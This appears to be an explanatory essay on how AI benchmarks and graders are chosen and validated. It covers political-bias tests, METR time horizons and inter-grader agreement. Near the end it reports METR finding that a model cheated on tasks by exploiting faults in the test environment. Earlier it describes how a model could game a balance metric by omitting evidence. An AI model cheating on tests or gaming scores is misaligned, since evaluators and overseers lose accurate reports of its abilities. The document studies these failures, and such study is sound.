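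Desai and colleagues warn against treating weak agreement as evidence of bad measurement, because a safety concept may have many aspects. They compare it to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. Many papers described their concepts so vaguely that the researchers had to group the benchmarks themselves, which makes weak agreement within a group harder to interpret. Their label "unsafe behavior" covers both hazardous knowledge and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and there is little reason to expect the two to go together. "Bias" covers both tests in the table above. Rankings alone can't show whether two teams measured different things well or the same thing badly. Telling which happened requires explicit definitions, which many papers lack.

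Strong agreement between benchmarks also needs careful interpretation. Capability benchmarks with different labels agreed about as well as those with the same label, except for summarisation. A buyer who chose a model by its "reasoning" rank would often have made the same choice by its "knowledge" rank. A general ability that raises scores on every benchmark may explain this, and Desai and colleagues say their analysis doesn't remove its effect.

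Some labels did mark a real difference. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so rankings for refusal and for avoiding over-refusal had an average correlation of −0.42.

The researchers also estimated how strongly a shared concept and a shared score format each predicted that two benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension or refusal would produce similar rankings. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for concept. When they sorted formats into only two groups, graded by an AI model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

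The second pair of figures is weaker evidence than it looks. In that comparison, AI models graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and no others, so format and concept overlapped almost completely and the analysis could hardly separate their effects. A comparison within the bias benchmarks is more convincing. On average, the correlation between gender bias and racial bias scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks.

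BBQ is the clearest case of a doubtful label. Its accuracy score had a higher average correlation with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). One possible reason is that a model could answer "John" to the gym question either because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly and overlooks that the text doesn't give the answer. Accuracy could therefore improve through better reasoning with no change in prejudice. BBQ also has a separate bias score, which this finding doesn't cover, but developers report accuracy more often. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ was the only bias benchmark OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

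DecodingTrust-Fair correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, by 0.14, and its correlation with knowledge was negative. Models that know more about real income gaps may reproduce them in their predictions. This finding is less secure than the one about BBQ, because the researchers formed the idea after looking at correlations in the same data. For BBQ, an earlier study had already suggested that accuracy was related to reasoning.

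They also split the models into those released before and after October 2024. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups, and all nine held when they changed the AI grader on four benchmarks. The patterns are fairly stable, but their meaning is still open to argument.

### Benchmarks as theoretical commitments

Benchmark designers must decide what counts as evidence of a capability and what would show its absence. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that these decisions amount to a theory of the capability, which researchers seldom examine. They treat success on the benchmark as evidence of the wider capability, and developers build systems that succeed on it. Eventually the field comes to understand the capability as whatever the benchmark can detect. Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops tracking a fixed target once people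 aim at the measure, because here the meaning of the target changes too.

The proposed remedy is to identify the mechanism a claimed capability requires, then ask whether a system without that mechanism could pass the test. Kalaitzidis applies this to a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI that learns autonomously. One of their suggested tests counts the trials a system needs to learn a new task and compares the number with a human's. A system might match the human number without learning from the effects of its own actions, even though at least one of the theories they draw on requires such learning. Kalaitzidis would interrupt the feedback from the system's actions and see whether learning suffers.

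Data from Desai and colleagues support the claim that benchmarks contain theoretical commitments. Using BBQ accuracy to measure bias assumes that sound inference from a short text is evidence of a lack of bias, but an unprejudiced model can score lower because it reasons poorly.

The claim that benchmarks gradually change the concept is much harder to test. Format had a larger effect relative to concept among newer models, as one would expect if developers were building models to do well on the tests. But the overlap between format and concept affects this comparison too, and the data don't include any information about developers' aims.

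Kalaitzidis also holds that researchers can't see the limits of their field's theory while working within it. The over-refusal benchmarks are evidence against this. Refusal benchmarks could not penalise excessive caution, so researchers used ordinary methods to build new tests for it, and these rank models very differently. Kalaitzidis could reply that comparing benchmarks exposes only the assumptions on which they differ. For example, Desai and colleagues left out every test that needed more than one exchange with the model, so no correlation in their data could show what single-exchange tests miss.

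Kalaitzidis says the framework should be rejected if standard benchmarks predict relevant behaviour in new conditions at least as well as criteria based on mechanisms. The paper contains one worked audit and no benchmark scores, so that comparison has not yet been made.

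## Choosing which behaviours count

An evaluator who has defined a concept still has to choose which behaviours will represent it. One way to avoid this choice is to define the concept as whatever the test measures. The physicist Percy Bridgman came close to this in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), where he proposed that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. Length, for example, means what one gets by laying a measuring rod end to end. Einstein had shown that physicists called distant events simultaneous without ever having worked out how to check, and Bridgman wanted to protect physics from another surprise of that kind.

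On this view, called operationalism, the selection objection doesn't apply. If "good assistant" means "an assistant with a high average on these five behaviours", there is nothing more to being a good assistant that the five could misrepresent.

But every new test then defines a new concept. Nobody can lay rods from the Earth to the Sun, so astronomers measure the distance with light and angles. Bridgman accepted that this was, strictly, a different concept from length measured with rods and should have a different name. The five behaviours in the A and B table would likewise give 31 concepts of a good assistant, one for each possible selection. Two evaluators who chose different selections could not disagree about whether A or B was better, because they would be talking about different things. Nobody could improve a test either, since the revised version would measure something else. Yet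 most readers of such scores have a single question in mind, which is which assistant to use.

Bridgman allowed a single name for two sets of operations if they give the same results wherever both apply. A surveyor can measure a field with a tape or with light and get the same length, within error. Evaluators can similarly check whether tests that share a name agree with each other, and benchmarks labelled "bias" often don't.

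### When a selection can reverse the order

For each behaviour *i*, let *dᵢ* be A's score minus B's. In the table, the five values are +10, −20, +10, −15 and +5. Give each behaviour a weight *wᵢ* that is zero or positive, with at least one weight above zero. A's lead in the weighted total is

*D* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *wₙdₙ*

A wins if *D* is positive and B wins if it is negative. Leaving a behaviour out means giving it a weight of zero, so every selection is also a choice of weights. An evaluator can make either assistant win exactly when at least one *d* is positive and at least one is negative. The proof takes two lines:

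- If *dᵢ* > 0 and *dⱼ* < 0, testing behaviour *i* alone makes A win, and testing *j* alone makes B win.
- If no *d* is negative, no term of *D* is negative, so B can't win. If no *d* is positive, A can't win, for the same reason.

The result helps explain why A wins 10 of the table's 31 equal-weight selections and B wins 18. A wins all seven selections that omit both of the behaviours on which B does better, and B wins all eight that include both. A wins three of the 16 selections that include just one of them.

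The count of 18 against 10 does not give odds in B's favour, because it treats every selection equally, including the one that tests only formatting. It also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the behaviours. Suppose the evaluator splits "answers correctly" into science questions and history questions, and A scores 90 and B scores 80 on each. The test content and scores are unchanged, but the equal-weight means are now 82.5 for both assistants, and a three-way split would put A ahead.

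If A beat B on every behaviour, which decision theorists call dominance, no selection of behaviours could put B ahead. The selection objection therefore holds only when each assistant leads on at least one behaviour. If the five differences were unrelated and each equally likely to favour either assistant, one assistant would dominate the other in only 1 in 16 comparisons. With ten behaviours, this would happen in 1 in 512.

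Real benchmark scores are correlated, which makes it more common for one model to lead on every benchmark than if the scores were unrelated. Capability benchmarks mostly rank models in the same order, so a much stronger model will often lead on all of them. Safety benchmarks agree less, so the evaluator's choice of benchmarks is more likely to decide which model ranks higher on safety than which ranks higher on general capability.

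A dominant result holds for any selection from the list of candidate behaviours, but somebody chose that list, and the result may not hold for behaviours left off it. To challenge the result, a critic has to name a missing behaviour, argue that it matters and show that the order reverses on it. Pointing out that people chose the behaviours is not enough. An evaluator can test whether the order reverses.

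### Two tests of political even-handedness

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (9 October 2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (13 November 2025) describe tests of political bias in the companies' models. Both tests used automatic graders and focused mainly on American politics, but they counted different behaviours.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
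| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics, each from five political slants | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, each from two opposing perspectives |
| Object of the grade | A single answer | The two answers to a pair |
| Behaviours counted | Dismissing the user's view; amplifying the user's slant; presenting political opinions as the model's own; one-sided coverage; unjustified refusal | Equally good help for both sides; acknowledging opposing arguments; refusal |
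| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Models tested | Four, all from OpenAI | Six, from five companies |

OpenAI scored answers for bias from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The highest averages were 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Emotionally charged questions produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

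Anthropic reported a percentage for each behaviour. On even-handedness, its main measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. GPT-5 came fifth of six here but was among the least biased models in OpenAI's evaluation. The results don't conflict, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with its own older models. Anthropic also ran Claude with its usual standing instructions, which tell it to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any.

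The two selections could lead to different verdicts on the same answers. In an invented case, one user complains bitterly about gun control, another complains just as bitterly about the lack of it, and a model warmly agrees with each. The answers are equally long, helpful and well argued, so the model would do well on Anthropic's even-handedness measure, but OpenAI's grader would mark down both answers for amplifying each user's slant.

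OpenAI's grader sees each answer alone, so it can miss unequal treatment of two sides. If a model writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, each answer may be acceptable by itself. Anthropic uses almost exactly this example to explain what its paired method should catch. Anthropic also says that Claude should avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, but none of its three measures scores that directly, while OpenAI has a separate category for it.

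Anthropic's figures also illustrate the dominance result. If acknowledging opposing views more often is better and refusing more often is worse, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats Llama 4 on all three measures: 94% to 66% on even-handedness, 35% to 31% on opposing views, and 3% to 9% on refusals. No selection from the three can put Llama 4 ahead. Grok 4 leads Sonnet 4.5 by two points on even-handedness and almost never refuses, while Sonnet leads by one point on opposing views. An evaluator could put either one ahead by choosing which measures to count, although gaps of one or two points may be noise.

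The original post gave Sonnet 4.5 only 28% on opposing views, compared with 31% for Llama 4. This made the comparison look mixed until Anthropic corrected the figure eleven days later, an error that could be found without any view about politics.

Deciding which direction is better does require an interpretation. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want a paragraph of objections in it. If a high rate of acknowledging the other side counts against a model, the difference between Sonnet and Llama 4 on that measure changes sign, and Sonnet no longer dominates. The theorem about weights assumes that everyone agrees which end of each scale is better.

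Changing the grader had a modest effect. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a subsample, and GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. The correlation between the two graders' scores for the models was 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing views and 0.82 for refusals. But this agreement covers only the three behaviours Anthropic chose, so it doesn't show whether others should count too. Anthropic warns that very different measures of political bias are possible and might give quite different results.

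Anthropic also describes a trade-off in the number of behaviours. The more features an evaluator requires to match, the fewer models will count as even-handed. If each feature independently has a 90% chance of matching in a pair of answers, the pair has a 73% chance of matching on three features and a 35% chance of matching on ten. Anthropic says it settled on a "happy medium". Its choice therefore affects both how even-handed models look in general and which model looks best.

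The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of behaviours. OpenAI applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed any sign of political bias. Part of the reason is that few people ask about politics. If one message in a hundred were political, the same figure would mean that up to 1% of political answers showed bias. OpenAI took its test topics from the platforms of the main American parties and from prominent cultural disputes, and wrote versions of each question from positions ranging from liberal to conservative. None were written from the point of view of a libertarian or socialist who thinks both parties share a bias.

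Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that the company's test concerns something other than the objectivity OpenAI says it wants. The name matters because "objective" suggests that the five behaviours are all there is to look for, whereas "amplifies the user's slant" describes a behaviour that a reader can look for in an answer.

Evaluators can also ask users whether they see slant in a model's answers. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. This method lets users decide what counts as slant. It may pick up word choices that neither company lists, but it can also count an accurate answer as slanted because readers dislike it. The researchers still choose the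 topics and the people they ask.

### Accurate answers and equal treatment

Neither company scores factual accuracy as a separate behaviour. Anthropic includes accuracy in its description of how Claude should behave, and OpenAI's category for dismissing the user's view excludes ordinary factual disagreement. But an evaluator who leaves accuracy out of the score may reward a model for sacrificing it.

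Suppose twelve sound studies support the claim that a policy raised employment, and two support the claim that it lowered employment. One user asks for research supporting the first claim, and another asks for research supporting the second. An accurate model gives the first user a much stronger case. Anthropic's grader checks whether the two answers have similar depth and strength of evidence, so the accurate model may lose marks. A model could raise its score by omitting ten of the twelve studies or by exaggerating the two on the other side.

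Both companies limit the conflict by restricting when balance applies. Anthropic wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user hasn't asked for a single side. These limits are sensible, but somebody has to decide which questions are settled and which viewpoints are legitimate. The two political sides may disagree about exactly that on a topic such as the effect of immigration on wages. Even if the evaluator publishes a ruling for each topic, the score will still depend on who made the rulings.

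The US government set out its own definition of neutrality in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The order sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they should be nonpartisan and should not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The order's example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

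The order thus makes accuracy a separate principle, which neither company's scoring does. It also refers to developers' intent, which nobody can determine from a model's answers. A model that picked up a slant from its training data and one whose developers put it there could produce the same text and get the same score on both companies' tests. Naming diversity, equity and inclusion as the example of a dogma is itself a choice, and many supporters of those policies would not call them one.

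One remedy is to measure several things that can conflict, as *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends. In its example of automated hiring, an evaluator can measure how well the system identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects from different groups at equal rates, and whether its performance holds for applicants from other settings. The article claims that using several measures disciplines judgement, not that it removes it. For political bias, an evaluator could report accuracy alongside even-handedness, so that a model that hid ten studies would score better on even-handedness but worse on accuracy. Each added measure makes it less likely that one model leads on all of them. The article also recommends that independent researchers and affected users take part in periodic reviews of what evaluators count as harm, which addresses the objection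 that the list of candidate behaviours is itself a choice.

### Measuring what a program can check

OpenAI chose its five behaviours by looking for patterns in its models' answers, and it wanted behaviours that a grader could score reliably. A kind of bias that is hard to score was therefore unlikely to make the list. The international network warned that automated grading draws evaluators towards whatever machines can readily score, and that warning applies well beyond politics.

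Suppose a program can check 40 of the 100 tasks in a job, and a model succeeds on 80% of the checkable tasks and 30% of the others. The model scores 80% on a test of the checkable tasks but can do only half the job. In general, if a fraction *p* of the work is checkable, and the success rates are *s* on that part and *u* on the rest, the test overstates success by (1 − *p*)(*s* − *u*). Here that is 0.6 × 50, or 30 percentage points. This error is zero if the model does equally well on both kinds of task, but rerunning the test does not reduce it.

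*s* is likely to be larger than *u*. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which they reward successful attempts, and this works best where a program can recognise success. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that progress has sped up on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted. It notes that correctness in these fields is easy to verify automatically, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. Evaluators and developers therefore both favour tasks that a program can check.

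The best-known case is METR's chart of time horizons, the measure that AISI used in its work on token budgets. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, pays skilled people to attempt each task, records how long successful attempts take, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to that time. Its 50% horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, whereas AISI's figures used 80%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the suite contains over a hundred self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check.

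In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own statement in a 2025 paper that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". The tasks also involve no other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin concludes that the graph has almost no bearing on whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

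METR accepts much of Witkin's premise. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work, reports that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Readers can still use the chart to compare models on software tasks with clear answers, a narrower use than the one Witkin criticizes.

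Task selection has a large effect on results, even among software tasks of similar length. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator could therefore get a reproducible score of 100% or 0% at that length by keeping only the first third or only the second.

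*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a further problem with replacing the clean tasks. In a real workplace, people may not know at first which task needs doing, and they may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. Adding such work makes the selection more representative, but a program can no longer mark it.

### METR's harder tasks

METR took that step in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present evidence from tests of public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, which the full title describes as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that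 would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

Two of the new tasks cover work that the older selection left out. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

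Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are somewhat hard to reconcile, and the second better shows the change over time. Both depend on where METR's researchers set the bar. Other researchers might want different things from an evaluation, but they would probably agree on whether a program passes its tests.

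Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

The choice of behaviours also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a separate METR report, from earlier in November, on progress inside Anthropic. Using the company's own index of benchmark results, METR estimated that the pace of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement. The confidence interval doesn't account for any such overstatement, because it covers only uncertainty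 about the index, not the tasks left out of it. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so outsiders can't redo the estimate with a different selection of tasks.

### Benchmark tasks and office tasks

The technology writer Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares benchmark results with company records of how AI performs on employees' research tasks. He argues that offline tests with mechanical marking favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. From the records, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools.

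To estimate time horizons from benchmarks, Naam uses a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on a general index of AI capability corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

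Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons don't carry over directly to research work, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from the selection of tasks. METR bases its times on skilled people who are new to the problem, much like recent hires. Naam reports an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If specialists are ten times faster and the companies' figures reflect specialists' time, the remaining gap is only three- or fourfold. Messier tasks, stricter marking and errors in the extrapolation could each explain part of that gap.

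The required success rate matters too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November update to the data Naam draws on, reports that agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A reader who is satisfied with success about half the time will measure the tasks AI can handle in hours, while one who wants 80% will measure them in minutes. METR publishes time horizons at both levels, so readers can choose which to use.

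According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, and people disagree about how to interpret the difference. METR tells readers in its guidance that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's daily work. This answers part of Naam's criticism, but not his objection to forecasters who extend the benchmark trend to real research.

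Evaluating agents on real work instead of a benchmark still involves a selection of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Any overall success rate depends on how many tasks of each kind employees gave the agents. If employees learn what the agents do well and give them more of it, the rate will rise even if the agents haven't improved.

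## Grading the behaviour

A user asks an assistant what year two countries signed a treaty. The right answer is 1912, and the assistant writes "Probably 1912, but check." If the evaluator counts both correct answers and admissions of doubt, this reply needs two grades. A program, a person or another AI model could assign them.

### One answer, three graders

The simplest program compares the reply with a stored reference answer. If the reference is "1912" and the rule requires identical text, the reply fails because of its three extra words. If the rule only requires "1912" to appear somewhere, the reply passes, but so would "It was certainly not 1912". To grade admissions of doubt, the program could search for phrases such as "probably", but it would then credit "The treaty dates from 1912, as you probably learned at school", which expresses no doubt about the date. All the interpretation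 happens beforehand, when somebody chooses the reference answer and the phrases.

A person would work from a rubric, a written scoring guide. Suppose it awards two points if the assistant makes clear which part of its answer may be wrong, one point if it expresses doubt only in general terms, and none otherwise. One grader gives the reply two points because the year is the only fact in it, so the doubt must be about the year. Another gives it one point because "but check" is a stock phrase that some assistants attach to everything. Neither has misread the rubric. The evaluator could add a sentence about stock phrases, but graders would then have to decide which phrases count.

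An AI model given the same rubric also has to interpret it. Suppose it assigns a 51% probability to a grade of two and 49% to a grade of one. At temperature zero, on a server where batching doesn't affect the output, it will return a two every time. With some randomness, it would return a one on nearly half the runs, and the evaluator would at least learn that the case was close.

How the model interprets "makes clear" depends on its training, which includes a great deal of human writing and usually many human ratings of earlier answers. A deterministic AI grader still applies the judgements it learned there, and nobody can read them off the model as they could read a list of phrases in a program. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that AI graders are often inconsistent with themselves from one run to the next. Fixing the output would give each answer one stable grade,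 but that grade would be no better founded than those the model gave on other runs.

A rubric also doesn't ensure that a model grades as the rubric's writers would. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes a test based on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Several models wrote exam papers, and GPT-4o graded them using the evaluation criteria and the correct legal analysis. Its marks were uniformly higher than the human committee's, and it barely separated the much better papers from the much worse one. GPT-4o and the committee gave broadly similar marks for style and language but differed over legal reasoning, where GPT-4o largely overlooked the weaknesses the committee had listed. This was a single exam with an old grader, so it is weak evidence about how well current models mark legal work. But a lack of information can't explain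 the result, since GPT-4o had the correct analysis.

Some of these learned preferences are regular enough to detect. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) trained a program to tell AI grades from human ones and used it to measure biases related to an answer's length, complexity and confidence. If a grader favours confident answers, it may mark down "Probably 1912, but check" for the hesitation that the rubric rewards.

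### Agreement beyond chance

Evaluators usually check a grader by comparing its grades with another grader's. Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail. Each passes 80 answers, and their grades match on 80 of the 100.

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 70 | 10 |
| First grader fails | 10 | 10 |

Agreement of 80% sounds high, but two graders who each passed 80% of the answers at random would also agree often. Both would pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so their expected agreement is 0.68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

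κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. For these two graders it is 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.375. It is so low because, as the table shows, both graders failed only 10 of the 30 answers that at least one of them failed.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement depends on how many answers each grader passes. If each passed 50 of the 100 answers and they agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.6. If the first grader passed 80 and the second passed all 100 without reading them, they would also agree on 80, but kappa would be zero.

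*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, August 2026), a paper on reliability in the evaluation of AI agents, describes a preprint that compared several graders in this way. Two people who marked the same work agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. A single AI grader reached 0.567, and a panel of three AI models reached 0.432. A program that searched for matching text would have given the same grades on every rerun, but its kappa against each of the two people was 0.049, almost the level expected by chance.

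Cohen's kappa applies only when the same two graders mark every item. It also weights all disagreements equally, so on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Caban recommends other statistics for panels and graded scales, including Krippendorff's alpha, which also has a maximum of 1 but can account for the size of a disagreement and for missing grades.

None of these formulas determines how much agreement is enough. On a much-cited scale from the behavioural sciences, 0.375 counts as "fair". Caban thinks the scale has no special authority for AI evaluation and proposes minimum values of alpha that rise with the consequences, from 0.67 for exploratory work to 0.80 for decisions about deployment. The principle is sensible, but people who weigh the consequences differently could defend other numbers.

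### Agreement on the wrong standard

Two graders who both prefer long answers can agree perfectly even when their grades mainly reflect length. This is a particular risk when one AI model checks another, because models learn from much of the same text. It may also partly explain why a shared score format predicted similar benchmark rankings better than a shared concept did.

The material that graders receive can also be at fault. Many tests of AI agents use another model to play the customer. Caban cites a study with real participants in four countries, which found that these simulated customers gave a less accurate picture for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. Graders might agree about every simulated conversation, yet their scores would still misrepresent how well the agent serves some real customers.

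AI assistance can raise agreement by pulling people towards a single standard. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight professional sleep scorers mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. The scorers marked some recordings alone and others with suggestions from an AI model. The researchers judged the results against two expert standards: the labels from the clinic that supplied the recordings, and a consensus calculated from the scorers' own markings.

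The AI was trained on the clinic's labels. Scorers with AI assistance matched those labels significantly better than scorers without it, and they differed less from one another. Kraft and colleagues note that performance diverged between standards, so the same improvement can't be assumed when scorers are judged against the participants' consensus. Suppose the clinic marks 100 arousals in a recording and the consensus accepts only 80 of them. If an AI perfectly reproduces the clinic's labels, a scorer who accepts all 100 of its suggestions will make no errors by the clinic's standard but 20 false alarms by the consensus. Anyone who reports that assistance improved accuracy therefore needs to say whose labels were used to measure it. The researchers also chose recordings on which the AI performed fairly well, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary use.

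### Ratings with more than one defensible answer

Low agreement may mean that the graders are careless, that the rubric is vague, or that informed graders disagree for good reasons. For example, people from different places may disagree about whether a joke is toxic because the same words are more hostile in one place than in another. Training them until they agree would raise kappa by discarding a real difference.

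*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which a single grader may find several ratings reasonable. Evaluators normally make each person choose one rating, treat the most common choice as correct and look for the AI grader that matches it most often. They can instead let each person select every rating they consider reasonable, and the researchers call this selection a response set.

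Suppose 100 people rate one online comment. Twenty consider only "toxic" a reasonable label, 30 consider only "not toxic" reasonable, and 50 consider both reasonable. When forced to choose, 40 of these 50 pick "toxic" to be safe. The count is then 60 to 40 for "toxic", and an AI grader that answers "not toxic" is marked wrong. Yet 80 of the 100 people consider "not toxic" reasonable, and only 70 consider "toxic" reasonable. The forced choices can't show this, because a group in which 60 people accept only "toxic" and 40 accept only "not toxic" would produce the same count.

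Guerdan and colleagues express the general case as

*O* = *F*(*E* *θ*)

where *θ* describes how many people would hold each response set on careful reflection, *E* adds their slips of attention, *F* describes how they choose when they must give a single rating, and *O* is the set of ratings that the evaluator sees. Humans and AI models may have different habits in *F*. An AI grader can then look bad because it breaks ties differently, or look good because it breaks them in the same way. The model assumes that everyone who rates an item is equally prone to slips and breaks ties with the same probabilities, which is a considerable simplification for a diverse group.

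Guerdan and colleagues ran experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, AI graders selected by the usual method performed 31% worse than those selected with response sets, which are part of the researchers' own method. Still, the experiments show that the form in which people give their ratings can change which AI grader an evaluator chooses.

Response sets record disagreement but don't resolve it. A company that filters comments still has to decide whether to remove one that half of its readers would call toxic. Guerdan and colleagues treat the choice of cutoff as a policy decision. An evaluator can change the cutoff and recompute the results only if they kept the response sets, not just the majority rating.

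### Reading facts and making judgements

The survey in *Measurement Without Validity* measures how much graders agree on two kinds of question about the same material. Caban coded 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and gave the full texts and the coding instructions to three AI models from different companies. The four coders agreed more on which agreement statistic, if any, a paper reported (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834) than on whether that statistic suited the way the ratings were collected (0.536).

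A coder can find the answer to the first question in the paper. To answer the second, the coder has to judge whether a design satisfies the assumptions behind a statistic. The share of papers judged to have misused or omitted the statistics ranged from 60.7% to 84.4% depending on the coder, and Caban's own figure was 80.0%. An evaluator who used only one of the AI models and made it fully deterministic could have published 60.7% or 84.4%, depending on the model.

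The finding that 26 of the 55 papers reported no chance-corrected statistic is firmer, because it depends only on the first question. It still isn't an estimate for the whole field, because Caban chose papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, and five of the 55 involved no rating that could have been checked. The AI coders also had to quote the sentence each code was based on, and between 8% and 10% of their quotations did not appear in the papers.

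Fixed scoring programs raise a different difficulty, because their perfect consistency can take the place of a check on whether the scores are correct. Three of the four benchmarks that Caban examined for grading reliability use a single deterministic rule, so there is no second grader to compare it with. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks, and only someone who looked at what the agents had done would see the problem.

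### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which a single grading rule changed the estimate of the model's 50% time horizon more than twentyfold. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on the same harness. It counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows.

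The rule has such a large effect because of how METR calculates the horizon. It fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

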